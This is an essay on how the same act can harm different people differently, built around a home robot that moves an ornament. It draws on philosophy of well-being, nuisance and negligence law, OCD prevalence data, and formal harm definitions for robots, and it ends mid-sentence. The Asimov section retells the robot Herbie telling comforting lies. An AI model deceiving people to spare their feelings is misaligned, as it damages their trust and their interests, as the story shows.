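# Individual variation in what counts as harm, and how a robot could learn a person's sensitivities

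## The moved object and the questions it raises

Individual variation in harm means that the same act can make one person's life worse and leave another's unchanged. Philosophers encounter it when they ask what harm is, as do clinicians when they treat people whom small changes distress badly. It is also a practical problem for designers of home robots, because a robot that cleans and tidies handles other people's belongings all day, mostly unobserved.

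A robot dusting a shelf lifts a china ornament, wipes underneath, and sets it down five centimetres to the left of where it stood. Nothing breaks, the shelf is clean, and most people would never notice the change. A resident with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may notice at once, feel acute distress, and be unable to focus on anything else until the ornament is back in its place.

### What OCD is, and how often it concerns order

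OCD is a disorder of obsessions and compulsions. *Characteristics and predictors of family accommodation in Turkish individuals with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Kuru, Çelik Erden and colleagues, 2023) defines obsessions as unwanted thoughts, impulses or fantasies that often cause serious distress. Compulsions are physical or mental acts that the person feels driven to repeat in response to an obsession or according to strict rules.

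Obsessions in OCD can concern almost anything, including a fear of hurting someone or doubt about one's own identity. In *Reassurance Robots*, a study of what people with OCD write about chatbots, Barkhuff (2026) sets out to correct the common belief that the disorder is a strong liking for cleanliness or order. People who hold that belief would see the resident's reaction to the moved ornament as a matter of taste. Someone who likes a tidy shelf enjoys arranging it and loses a little pleasure when it is out of order, while someone with a compulsion arranges it to make distress stop and may not enjoy it at all.

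The disorder is fairly common and usually not severe. Stein, Ruscio and colleagues (2025), in *Obsessive-compulsive disorder in the World Mental Health surveys*, pooled face-to-face interviews with 26,136 adults in ten countries. They found that 4.1% had met the criteria at some time in their lives and 3.0% in the previous twelve months. The lifetime figure ranged from 0.4% in Murcia, Spain, to 5.5% in Shenzhen, China, so the average is a poor guide to any one place. Of the past-year cases, 27.5% were very mild, 47.0% mild, 22.9% moderate and 2.7% severe. Only 19.8% of these people had received any mental health treatment in that year, and Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of cases in the United States go undetected or undiagnosed. A robot that took care only with diagnosed people would therefore miss many others who need the same care.

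A diagnosis would not settle much anyway, since only some people with OCD have symptoms that concern order. In a supplement to the survey, *World Mental Health (WMH) sample characteristics by World Bank income categories*, 550 of the 1,037 people with lifetime OCD (about 53%) had obsessions or compulsions about ordering. Studies of patients found similar proportions. Kuru and colleagues found obsessions about symmetry in 51.1% of 92 patients. Vellozo, Fontenelle and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetry Dimension in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, found ordering or arranging rituals in 535 of 1,001 Brazilian outpatients (about 53%).

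The same supplement reports that 5.3% of all the adults interviewed had ordering symptoms, and that only 41.3% of those people had ever had OCD. People without the disorder are much less likely to have such symptoms (about 3%, by arithmetic on these figures), but there are so many more of them that they make up the majority of those who do. Roughly half the people with the label "OCD" may therefore have no particular trouble with a moved ornament, and the label leaves out most of the people who report some trouble with order. Even ordering symptoms are only a rough sign that someone would mind a moved ornament, because they can concern one drawer and nothing else in the house.

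According to Vellozo and colleagues, people with symmetry symptoms often fear nothing specific. They have an unpleasant sense that something is incomplete, imperfect or not right, and they rearrange things until the arrangement looks "just right". Some people do fear that something terrible will happen if an ornament is out of place. But the review *Biomarkers of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Subtypes* cites a 2004 study by Radomsky and Rachman in which none of the participants with pronounced symmetry and ordering symptoms could name a threat that would follow if they left things alone.

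If the resident believed that a crooked ornament would bring bad luck, the robot could argue with the belief. But if the resident only senses that something is wrong, there may be no false belief to correct, and reassurance that nothing bad will happen would address a worry the resident does not have. The robot also can't rely on neatness to avoid upsetting the resident. If it lines the ornament up with the clock, the resident may find the shelf unbearable even if a visitor thinks it looks better.

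### Four other residents

Now put four other people in the same house, one at a time, and let the robot do exactly the same thing.

A blind resident finds things by position. She uses the ornament at the end of the shelf as a landmark and keeps her glasses case a hand's width to the right of it. After the ornament is moved during dusting, she reaches for the case and knocks the ornament over. The main problem is that her way of getting about her own room has stopped working without warning, though she may also be annoyed.

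An autistic resident relies on sameness. For him, let us suppose, the trouble lies in the unannounced change more than in the exact spot. Had someone told him the day before that the ornament would move, he might have managed well enough, and putting it back now is one more change. The same warning would do little for the resident with OCD, to whom the new position would feel wrong however politely it was announced. (Neither description fits everyone with the condition. They are two people, and their neighbours with the same diagnoses may be quite different.)

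A resident with dementia can lose an object when somebody moves it. Moving an ornament five centimetres along an open shelf may do her no harm, but if the same distance puts it behind a photograph, she may lose it, because she looks where it used to be and does not search further. She may also forget that she owned it, in which case she will never complain.

The last resident owns the ornament and does not care where it stands, so the dusting was a small benefit to him. The robot could bother him only by taking precautions that other people would want, such as asking him every morning whether it may touch the shelf.

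The robot's arm made the same movement five times. One person had a painful feeling, one lost some practical control, one lost predictability, one lost a possession, and one lost nothing. The causes also differ. The resident with OCD is harmed only after seeing the ornament or learning that it moved, while the blind resident is worse off as soon as the robot lets go, before she knows about it. The size of the loss isn't proportional to the distance the object moves. Another five centimetres might make no difference to the resident with OCD, for whom the shelf is already wrong, but be decisive for the resident with dementia.

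Here, a sensitivity is a feature of a person that makes an act worse for them than for most people. Sensitivities can be bodily, sensory, practical or psychological. The blind resident's is as much a sensitivity as any other, although her feelings are not delicate.

### Three questions, and an ambiguity

People who argue about the ornament are often arguing about different questions: what makes moving it a harm, if it is one; how a machine could find out; and what the machine should do once it has.

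Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose everyone agrees that the resident with dementia is harmed when her ornament disappears behind the photograph. The robot still has no obvious way to learn this, because she will not report it and her behaviour may show nothing. Or suppose the robot knows precisely how much the resident with OCD suffers. That does not necessarily mean it should put every object back to the millimetre, since changes that other people make to spare the person distress, which clinicians call accommodation, tend to make the symptoms worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry similarly points out that a theory of what is good for people has no direct moral implications by itself. Someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still think it wrong to interfere with anyone who lives otherwise.

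The phrase "what counts as harm differs from person to person" is also ambiguous. It can mean that different things harm different people, or that harm itself is something different for each person. Only the first is obvious. A peanut can kill one dinner guest and feed another, but we don't conclude that poisoning means something different for each of them. Similarly, suppose that harm is a setback to how well a person's life goes, for all five residents. (How to measure a setback, and against what, is a matter for the formal definitions of harm.) Under that one definition, the robot can still harm four of the residents and not the fifth.

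Invariabilism holds that one account of well-being, or how well a life goes, is correct for every individual whose life can go well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most common view. Variabilists think the correct account may differ between individuals, for instance between adults and children, or between people with and without a disability. An invariabilist expects the same pattern of harm from moving the ornament as a variabilist does, so the example doesn't support variabilism, though it is sometimes treated as if it did. None of the five residents provides the kind of case needed to support variabilism, in which two people feel the same, want the same, and lose the same opportunities, but the act is still worse for one of them.

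### Three theories of well-being

If harm is a setback to well-being, the next question is what well-being is. The standard theories fall into three families, and each has somewhat different implications for the case of the ornament.

**Hedonism** identifies well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience mainly by its intensity and duration. On this view, the harm to the resident with OCD grows with the strength and length of the distress. The harm to the blind resident consists only of her irritation, fright or pain, which may seem too little. If the robot moves the ornament and puts it back before anyone comes home, it has harmed nobody. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life, without their knowing that the experiences weren't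 real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

**Desire theories** identify well-being with getting what one wants. On this view, moving the ornament harms the resident with OCD, even during the hour she is out, because she wants it in its place. The indifferent owner has no such desire, so the move does no harm.

Some desires seem a poor measure of a person's good. Derek Parfit imagined a drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with quite severe suffering for those who go without. If we simply add up satisfied desires, becoming addicted looks worthwhile. An ordering compulsion is somewhat similar, since it involves an urgent want, little or no pleasure in meeting it, and distress when it goes unmet. One fix is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. That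 helps with a resident who wants the ornament back but wants even more to stop needing it back. But the harm then depends on how she ranks the two desires, which the robot cannot learn by looking at the shelf.

**Objective list theories** name goods, such as knowledge or friendship, whose value does not consist merely in pleasure or satisfied desire. An ornament's position is presumably not on any such list, but moving the ornament does harm if it damages something that is. Some versions include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed way. The blind resident's loss then counts in full even if it doesn't bother her. The afternoon that the resident with OCD spent attending to the shelf counts as a harm to her partly because of what she didn't do with that time. Critics call these theories elitist because they can count a thing as good for someone who neither enjoys nor wants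 it. To meet this objection, hybrid versions hold that the goods on the list benefit a person only when that person enjoys or wants them.

In the plain cases, the choice of theory hardly matters. Under all three, severe distress that ruins an afternoon is a harm, and an owner who does not care is unharmed. The theories differ when the owner does not notice the move, when someone has a desire they would rather not have, and when someone has learned not to mind a loss. A household robot would often meet such cases.

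### Asimov's First Law

Science fiction took up this problem early. The best-known rule for robots, the First Law in Isaac Asimov's stories, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* entry traces that wording to the March 1942 story "Runaround".

The rule doesn't define harm. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a thought experiment for engineers and found the definition of injury and harm "particularly problematic", partly because a robot aware of human feelings would have to count psychological harm too. He also observed that robots in the stories often cannot do anything without some risk to somebody. In one story, a robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A rule against every harm, however slight,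 would have prevented that rescue, and would probably also prevent a robot from dusting the shelf.

Asimov had already explored psychological harm in "Liar!" (Astounding Science-Fiction, 1941). A manufacturing fault has produced a robot, Herbie, that can read minds. Herbie assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her, and tells the mathematician Bogert that the director, Lanning, has resigned. Both statements are false, but they are what the listeners hoped to hear. When the colleague mentions that he is about to marry someone else, Calvin works out what has happened. She asks Bogert and Lanning what kind of injury the law forbids. When Bogert answers that it forbids any kind, she asks whether that includes hurt feelings, a deflated ego or blasted hopes.

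Neither man disputes that these are injuries. Lanning begins to ask what a robot would know about such things, but stops when he remembers that this one reads minds. So Herbie has a broad definition of harm and complete access to what hurts each person, and still does damage. Its lies spare people pain for a day or so, but hurt Calvin far more when she learns the truth. A hedonist could say that she was better off while she believed the lie. A desire theorist would deny even that, because she wanted the man's love and never had it.

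Calvin takes revenge on Herbie by confronting it with a dilemma. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in its assembly, but learning the answer from a machine would hurt them. Herbie will therefore hurt them whether it answers or stays silent, and Calvin repeats this until the robot collapses. Herbie knew everything about these people that a household robot would have to guess at, but it had no way to weigh one hurt against another.

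## The case for one standard of harm for everyone

Once Lanning and Bogert conceded that hurt feelings were injuries, every option open to Herbie counted as harm. One remedy is to hold machines to a single public standard of harm instead of letting each person's reactions decide what counts. The standard would specify which setbacks matter and how large they must be. It would apply equally to the resident with OCD and to the owner who never looks at the shelf.

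People who defend one standard of harm for everyone may mean either of two rules. A common threshold sets the same limit on damage for everyone, but counts the damage that the particular person would suffer. An average-person test counts only what an ordinary person would suffer in the same position. If moving the ornament gives the resident with OCD an afternoon of acute distress, that might well exceed a common threshold. It wouldn't count as harm under the average-person test, because most people wouldn't notice that the ornament had moved.

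### A church bell in Massachusetts

Courts developed the average-person test in nuisance law, which deals with neighbours who disturb each other's use of their property. Thomas Elliott was in charge of a Roman Catholic church in a densely populated part of a town. Jesse Rogers, who lived nearby and was recovering from severe sunstroke, complained that the church bell sent him into convulsions. According to PastPaperHero's *Rogers v. Elliott*, a case brief for students, Rogers's doctor told Elliott this and asked him not to ring the bell. Elliott rang it as usual. Rogers sued, and in 1888 he lost in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court.

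In *Rogers v. Elliott*, Judge Knowlton measured the noise by its effect on "people generally", which excludes both people who are painfully sensitive to noise and those who have grown used to it. His main reason was predictability. If the law depended on one neighbour's sensitivity, a noisy factory could be lawful towards every tenant in the street but one. It could become unlawful when a new tenant moved in, a guest came to stay, or an invalid slept badly one night. Knowlton also cited a New Jersey case about a man who suffered because he could see, from his windows, workers in an undertaker's yard washing boxes that had held bodies. The judge in that case refused to stop the work, and asked how many other complaints would follow from the same principle.

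A robot's manufacturer is in much the same position as the factory owner, because it has to decide how the robot will dust before it knows who will live with it. Under an average-person test, an inspector can put the robot in a furnished room and count what it breaks, hides or leaves in a walkway, and a second inspector should reach the same verdict. Residents would also know in advance what they could complain about. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing robots that do no harm* that the trade-offs a robot may make are a political matter, which society should settle through democratic institutions. A manufacturer's private guess about whose distress counts would not meet that demand.

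A public standard also prevents every annoyance from counting as harm. In *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Tait (2025) points out that annoyance is a form of psychological distress, so the First Law's ban on even slight harms would cover it. The standard needs a minimum threshold to separate harm from the ordinary irritations of living with other people and their machines.

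Giving way to every complaint might produce more complaints. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, argues that when the law regulates offensive conduct, it can increase how much offence people take by encouraging the sensibilities behind it. His argument is about law, so it is at most a reason to look for the same effect in a household.

### Strong wishes and strong claims

These reasons are mostly practical, but the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a moral one. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) observed that nearly every theory of right and wrong needs some standard for comparing what an act does to different people. A subjective standard uses only the preferences of the people affected, while an objective standard uses something else, such as a list of interests that matter whoever has them.

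Scanlon imagined a man willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than the food, yet his claim on other people for help building it seems weaker than a claim for help getting enough to eat. His willingness to sacrifice his diet shows how strongly he wants the monument, but the urgency of his claim depends on what he wants help with.

Suppose a collector wants his ornaments kept in order of date as strongly as the resident with OCD wants hers left alone. A robot that judged harm by the strength of people's wishes would treat the two alike. On Scanlon's view, a robot could treat them differently, because moving her ornaments would take away her peace of mind for an afternoon, whereas the collector would lose only an arrangement. An objective standard can therefore protect anyone with unusual sensitivities, though people tend to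 assume it would count against them. Almost any list of urgent interests would include freedom from severe distress and being able to find one's way around one's own room.

Objective standards fit our intuitions better, but Scanlon admitted that he found the reasons for using them inconclusive and possibly circular. Saying that food is more urgent than the monument because it is the more serious interest doesn't explain why it is more urgent. A defender might say instead that people with different gods can all accept a list that includes food, but could never agree on one that ranked their monuments. That is a decent reason in a legislature, where claims compete for the same money, but a much weaker one in a house with one resident, where a robot may need only a few minutes to respect an odd wish.

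### Feinberg on the unusually sensitive

Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher, asked the narrower question of what the state may make a crime. He held that people suffer harm, in the usual legal sense, when someone invades their interests. He gave special importance to welfare interests, the things a person needs whatever else they want, such as health. Unpleasantness alone is not harm in this sense. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes his *Harm to Others*, which lists irritation, disgust, embarrassment and anxiety among experiences that are unhappy "but not necessarily harmful".

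So annoyance at the moved ornament isn't harm on this account, but distress that damages someone's health could be. The legislator in Feinberg's *Harm to Others*, however, can't examine people one by one, and so has to think about standard people with standard interests. Someone whose interests are unusual may get no protection from the resulting law.

In *Offense to Others*, the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Feinberg (1988) accepted that preventing shock, disgust and similar states is always a relevant reason for a prohibition. But he restricted this reason heavily, in part by discounting offence that arises from a person's abnormal susceptibility. He had gone further in an earlier book, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, where he wanted the law to prohibit only what is likely to offend almost everybody, so that a prejudiced majority could not outlaw innocent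 conduct because it disgusted them.

The discount is one factor among several in his test. As Simester and von Hirsch (2002) describe it in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, a legislator weighs how widespread and intense the offence is, and how easily people could avoid it, against the conduct's importance to the person doing it, whether that person could do it elsewhere, and its value to society. Most of the factors in the second group protect people's freedom to live as they choose. A dusting robot has no way of life for a prohibition to restrict. Its owner may have one, but he can usually get a clean shelf some other way. Even if the resident's distress were given half weight, leaving the ornament where it was might still be the better choice.

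Simester and von Hirsch think Feinberg counts too many things as offensive. They argue that disliking something is never enough to make it offensive, and that the objector must have a further reason. A stranger whose garish orange tie annoys you has done nothing wrong. But they allow that a close relationship can supply the reason, as when someone close to you wears the tie to your birthday party knowing you hate orange. Enforced togetherness can too, as when a submarine crew must look at the tie for three months. A home with a robot in it is more like the submarine than the street, because the resident can't walk away from the machine that cleans her bedroom. Even someone who rejects "I don't like it" as a reason can accept her inability to get away as a ground for heeding her sensitivity.

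### Why the law has two rules

The law has no single way of treating unusual victims. In negligence, the law of careless injury, a person who injures somebody cannot escape liability by showing that the victim would have suffered less without an unusually thin skull or weak heart. Lawyers call this the thin-skull rule, after a remark by the judge, Kennedy, in the English case of *Dulieu v White* (1901). A driver had let a horse-drawn van run into a public house, and the pregnant woman behind the bar fell ill from the shock and gave birth prematurely.

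The rule determines how much harm a careless person must pay for, but it does not make careful conduct careless. If a robot drops a heavy ornament on the foot of a resident with brittle bones, and the drop was its maker's fault, the maker pays for the fracture even though most feet would only have bruised. If the ornament fell despite all the care that could be expected, the resident's brittle bones alone are not grounds for a claim.

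Nuisance law traditionally took the opposite approach, as Rogers discovered. A year later, an English tenant met the same rule in *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889). He stored brown paper above a cellar that his landlord heated for making paper boxes, and the warmth dried the paper and lowered its value. He lost because the heat would not have harmed ordinary paper. The rule covers unusually sensitive uses of property as well as unusually sensitive people, as vLex's *Rogers v. Elliott* notes. The American law of unwanted touching is similar. A draft by the American Law Institute (2015) requires a touch to offend "a reasonable sense of dignity", which excludes a tap on the shoulder to ask someone in a cinema to turn off a phone.

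Not every court has followed the old rule. *Special Sensitivity and Nuisance* (Muttart, 2004), from an email discussion among lawyers, cites a 1996 British Columbia case in which a recording studio won damages for noise from the building site next door, despite its special sensitivity to sound. Also in 2004, the English Court of Appeal decided *Network Rail v Morris*, in which railway signalling equipment had interfered with the sound of electric guitars at another studio. The court moved away from abnormal sensitivity as a separate test and considered whether the railway could have foreseen the interference. It could not have, so the studio still lost.

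That change would matter to someone like Rogers, because the convulsions were foreseeable once the doctor had spoken to Elliott. Rogers might still have lost, since a court would also consider what neighbours can reasonably ask of each other, but Elliott could not have relied only on the rarity of Rogers's condition.

The two traditional rules are compatible because they serve different purposes. The thin-skull rule determines who bears a loss that somebody has already caused by carelessness, and it seems fairer for the careless person to bear it than the victim. It also spares courts an argument about how robust the victim ought to have been. Nuisance law determines whether a useful activity may continue at all, so a ruling for one sensitive neighbour can silence a church bell for the whole parish. A designer could sensibly adopt both ideas, basing the robot's default way of dusting on what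 would harm ordinary people, and what the maker owes after a careless accident on the harm to the actual victim.

### Tait's revised First Law

Tait believes that Asimov's laws failed because they were loosely worded and that exact definitions can fix them. Tait's First Law requires an AI to choose, from all its possible actions (including doing nothing), one that keeps expected physical and psychological damage to each identifiable person below a set threshold. The limit doesn't apply to a person who has given informed, revocable consent and whose competence to give it has been verified. The AI may not justify severe damage to one person by adding up benefits to many, so a medical robot can't kill a patient for his organs. It considers consequences only for a limited time ahead, since otherwise it might never finish working out the effects of a simple task like dusting.

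In symbols, the expected damage that an action *a* does to a person *h* is

d(a, h) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) r(t) dt ]

where r(t) is the rate at which the action damages that person at time t, T is the time horizon, and λ is a discount rate that gives later damage less weight. E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely the robot thinks it is on its current evidence. The robot compares the result with a threshold, X. Tait leaves X to the legal authorities of each country, which already decide how much harm makes someone liable. As the van and the bell show, though, those authorities measure the victim in more than one way.

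The threshold X is the same for everybody, but the damage d depends on the person, *h*. Suppose that moving the ornament distresses the resident with OCD by 10 units an hour for three hours. Ignoring the discount, d is 30 for her and 0 for the indifferent owner. If X is 10, the robot may move the ornament in his house but not in hers. Tait's law therefore sets a common threshold rather than an average-person test, so a robot needs a model of each person to obey it.

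Hutler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the engineering side. They argue that a robot has to infer danger from a feature of an object and a particular person's susceptibility to it, because danger is not a property of the object itself. In their view, a robot vacuum that bumps a toe has not harmed anyone, but a shop's cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly customer's cane may injure her seriously. One of the team is building a system that uses cameras to recognise people's vulnerabilities. A camera can detect a cane, but it provides much less evidence that a resident needs her ornament to stay where it is.

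If the robot knows nothing about her, it can only estimate the damage from how common such sensitivities are. In the World Mental Health surveys, 5.3% of adults had symptoms concerning order. If we generously assume that all of them would suffer 30 units from a moved ornament and that nobody else would suffer, the expected damage to a stranger is 0.053 × 30, or about 1.6. That is far below the threshold, so the robot may move the ornament. The common threshold then works almost like an average-person test. Tait includes the word "expected" partly to excuse damage that an AI could not reasonably have predicted, which is fair on the first morning. But the robot will be in the house for years, and the formula gives it no reason to learn more about her.

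The gap also weakens the claim that the law is easy to audit. Tait writes that, given a formal model of the system's predictions, anyone can compute whether its choices satisfied the First Law. That computation checks the robot's choice against the robot's own estimate. If the estimate put the resident's distress at zero, the audit will find no violation. To determine whether the robot harmed her, an auditor needs a separate estimate of how the move affected her, and the furnished test room can't provide one.

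### Whose consent?

The formula has another problem when two people share the house. In this example, the indifferent owner lives with the resident who has OCD, the threshold stays at 10, and the robot has three options with invented amounts of damage.

| Option | Damage to the owner | Damage to the resident with OCD |
|---|---|---|
| Move the ornament and dust under it | 0 | 30 |
| Dust around the ornament | 0 | 2 |
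| Leave the shelf dusty | 3 | 0 |

Tait's procedure first collects every action to which at least one person has validly consented, and the robot may choose any of them. If there are none, the robot considers the actions that keep every non-consenting person below the threshold and chooses the one with the smallest total damage.

Before anyone consents, the robot dusts around the ornament, which has the smaller total of the two permissible options. Then the owner mentions that he doesn't mind if the robot moves it. Moving it is now the only action anyone has consented to, so the robot moves it and ignores the 30 units of damage to the other resident. The owner has unintentionally consented on her behalf. Tait's combined policy for all three laws has the same flaw, because it accepts a request for any action that passes either test.

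Deleting the first step fixes the problem. The second step already handles consent, since it requires that each person either has consented or stays below the threshold, and moving the ornament fails that test because of her. This is also the more natural reading of the law as worded, which protects "each identifiable human". Tait offers the formal version to close loopholes, but it creates one in this case.

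The formula also has an error that affects cases with no good option. In those cases, it considers only actions that push every person over the threshold, and picks the least bad. Tait's example is two cars sinking in a river when the robot can reach only one. Saving either car leaves its occupants below the threshold, so neither rescue is a candidate. If the people in the cars are the only ones to consider, the formula selects doing nothing because it is the only candidate. If there is also an unharmed bystander on the bank, the formula has no candidates.

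Tait clearly intends the robot to carry out a rescue, and a formula that compared all the feasible actions would require one. Under the published formula, however, an auditor would have to pass a robot that left both cars in the river. The same fault would arise in households where every option hurts somebody.

### Declared exceptions

A more serious objection, which careful drafting can't remove, is that a common standard based on the average person permits severe harm to an unusual one. Rogers had convulsions and his doctor had explained the cause, but the ringing was still lawful. Knowlton himself separated the legal question from how Elliott should have treated the request "upon considerations of humanity".

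In *Offensive Conduct*, a philosophy dissertation, Narayan (1990) criticises the law's "standard person" on this ground. She argues that the law should routinely consider protecting groups whose interests are not standard, whether nature or society has made them vulnerable. She is more cautious about special cultural sensibilities, which would need special reasons for protection. On her approach, the blind resident would not have to present herself as an exception, because a standard that left out blind people was already defective.

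Negligence law has sometimes done the same. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), a blind man fell into a trench that workmen had guarded well enough for sighted people. The House of Lords held that the workmen should have allowed for blind pedestrians, whose presence on a pavement was foreseeable. A public standard for robots could also include the more common sensitivities, and an inspector could still test for them in the furnished room.

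For rarer sensitivities, defenders of a common standard propose declared exceptions, like those restaurants make for allergies. The restaurant tells people what is in the food, a diner declares an allergy, and the kitchen changes that person's meal while everyone else eats as before. The restaurant doesn't have to infer anyone's allergies. Employers have had to do something similar since *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951). A garage worker who could see with only one eye was blinded when a splinter of metal hit it. The House of Lords held that his employers, who knew about his eye, should have considered how much worse an eye injury would be for him when deciding whether to provide goggles.

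A resident could make such a declaration without disclosing a diagnosis. "Don't move anything on this shelf" is enough, and it gives the robot more information than "OCD" would. The instruction is public in the sense that an auditor can read it and check whether the robot complied.

But allergies are unusually well suited to this treatment. The list of likely triggers is short, doctors can often test for them, and people generally know what they must avoid. By contrast, a symptom of OCD may move from the shelf to the bathroom towels. And if residents can declare anything they like, they can again veto whatever annoys them. A defender could accept any declaration that is easy to respect, and ask whether the more burdensome ones protect something urgent in Scanlon's sense. That seems workable for a resident who knows what upsets her and can put it into words, but not for the resident with dementia,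 who has forgotten that she owns the ornament and will not declare anything.

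## The case for measuring harm by the person's own interests

The resident with dementia loses her ornament even if nobody has put the shelf off limits. We can count her loss if we drop the public standard and compare how her life goes after the move with how it would have gone without it. This comparison doesn't require her to be typical, have a diagnosis or complain.

Under the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna's (2015) formulation in *Harm* is that an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The closest world is roughly the one that differs least from ours apart from the missing event.

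On the counterfactual account, moving the ornament harmed the resident with OCD because she would have had an ordinary afternoon if the robot had left it alone. The same move slightly benefited the indifferent owner, whose afternoon would have been no different but whose shelf would have been dustier. The account applies in the same way to people who are unusually sensitive. In *Oppression, Harm, and Feminist Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Clair Baleshta quotes Feinberg's remark that when a sneeze breaks a window, we should blame the brittle glass. Feinberg may be right about blame, but on the counterfactual account the sneeze still left the window's owner worse off.

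### Shiffrin on harm and the will

Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, objects that comparisons like this treat harm and benefit as mirror images, which morally they don't seem to be. We usually have more reason to prevent or relieve a harm than to provide a benefit of the same size, or even a larger one. If harm and benefit are only steps down and up a scale, it is hard to see why a step down should matter more.

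Shiffrin only sketches an alternative, in which harm involves a serious clash between a person's will and their experience, life or circumstances. Pain is the clearest case, because it forces something alien into the person's consciousness. Most unfulfilled preferences do not qualify, but a severe loss can if it leaves someone in a situation foreign to her, given how she sees herself and what she has invested in her present life.

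On this view, the robot harms the resident with OCD because her distress is an intrusion of this sort. It probably harms the blind resident too, since she can no longer do what she sets out to do in her own room. A collector who finds one vase out of date order probably hasn't been harmed, and Scanlon's idea of urgency would imply roughly the same.

Shiffrin also thinks that a persistent desire can itself be a harm, whether or not anyone satisfies it, if the person disapproves of it and can't get rid of it. A resident who hates her need to have the ornament in one exact spot was already suffering this harm before the robot came into the room, and putting the ornament back doesn't remove it.

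The two views disagree about rescues. Suppose the ornament is about to topple, and the robot catches it and puts it somewhere new. A smashed ornament would have upset the resident more, so on the counterfactual account the robot has not harmed her. On Shiffrin's view, the robot has harmed her and was right to do so. This difference affects what the robot should do next. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life has done nothing wrong, but Shiffrin points out that the patient's condition still gives people strong reasons to provide pain relief and a prosthesis. Similarly, the robot should still attend to the resident's distress.

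The resident's distress involves a belief, because she becomes distressed only when she learns that the ornament has moved. Shiffrin discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that pain and nausea can give someone a claim against other people, while distress that depends on a belief, such as grief or indignation, can't do so by itself. On this view, the resident's distress might not count. But she need not believe that anything bad will follow, and her sense that the shelf is not right seems closer to nausea than to indignation. Shiffrin also treats grief as a harm, even though it depends on a belief.

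### Golf clubs, cannonballs and the cat

The counterfactual account has two well-known problems. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) illustrates both with examples about Batman. In the omission problem, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman merely failed to benefit him. By the same reasoning, a robot that leaves the shelf dusty harms the indifferent owner, and it harms him constantly, because there is always some useful job it isn't doing.

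In the pre-emption problem, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. At home, the robot might move the ornament just before the cat would have knocked it the same distance. Few people would excuse the robot on the grounds that the resident's afternoon was going to be ruined anyway.

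In *Harm*, De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that both problems arise because we rely on unstated ideas about well-being when we judge whether something was harmful, and the counterfactual account has no place for them. Supporters of the account see its compatibility with any theory of well-being as an advantage, but De Villiers-Botha argues that this neutrality is illusory.

Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, define harm much more briefly, as adversely affecting someone's well-being. They illustrate the definition's advantage with a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes but would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off without the act, so it isn't harmful on the counterfactual account, but the gas plainly affects him adversely. Moving the ornament likewise affects the person adversely, regardless of what the cat was about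 to do.

Johansson and Risberg don't analyse "adversely affect" any further, because they think we grasp the notion well enough to apply it. That may be enough for a philosopher sorting examples, but someone programming a robot needs a way to find out which acts adversely affect a resident.

Another way to fix the problem is to compare the person with how they were before. The resident was calm at five to ten and distressed at five past, so the robot harmed her regardless of the cat. The owner's shelf was already dusty, so leaving it alone makes him hardly any worse off. Zhou (2024) defends an account with such a historical baseline in *What it means for an event to harm*. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) also argues that the comparison with the past is more plausible than the counterfactual one.

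But comparing people only with their own past gives odd results when they were already doing badly. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother drugs him so that he stays as ill as he was. He is no worse off than before, though she has clearly harmed him. Unruh holds that a person suffers a harm if they are either worse off or badly off, and the second condition seems to cover the boy. A resident with dementia who has been missing half her belongings for months would presumably count as badly off too. Somebody then has to decide how badly off a person must be, and using the same threshold for everyone would bring back part of the public standard.

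Adam Wingårdh raises a newer objection, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that he wouldn't have been. For example, if the robot hadn't moved the ornament, it might have dusted around it, skipped the shelf, or knocked the ornament to the floor, and there may be no fact about which of these it would have done. *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (2022) raises a related problem. If physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals, any event's value for a person could range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.

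Engineers can get around this difficulty by stating what they are comparing the act with and assigning probabilities to what would have happened. This gives a machine something to calculate, though it may not answer the philosophical objection.

### Counterfactual harm as a formula

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the counterfactual account into a formula for machine learning. They begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a machine that looks only at survival can't choose between them. But unlike treatment 1, treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without treatment, and they make up 10% of all patients treated.

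Their measure of the harm that an action has done, once its outcome is known, is

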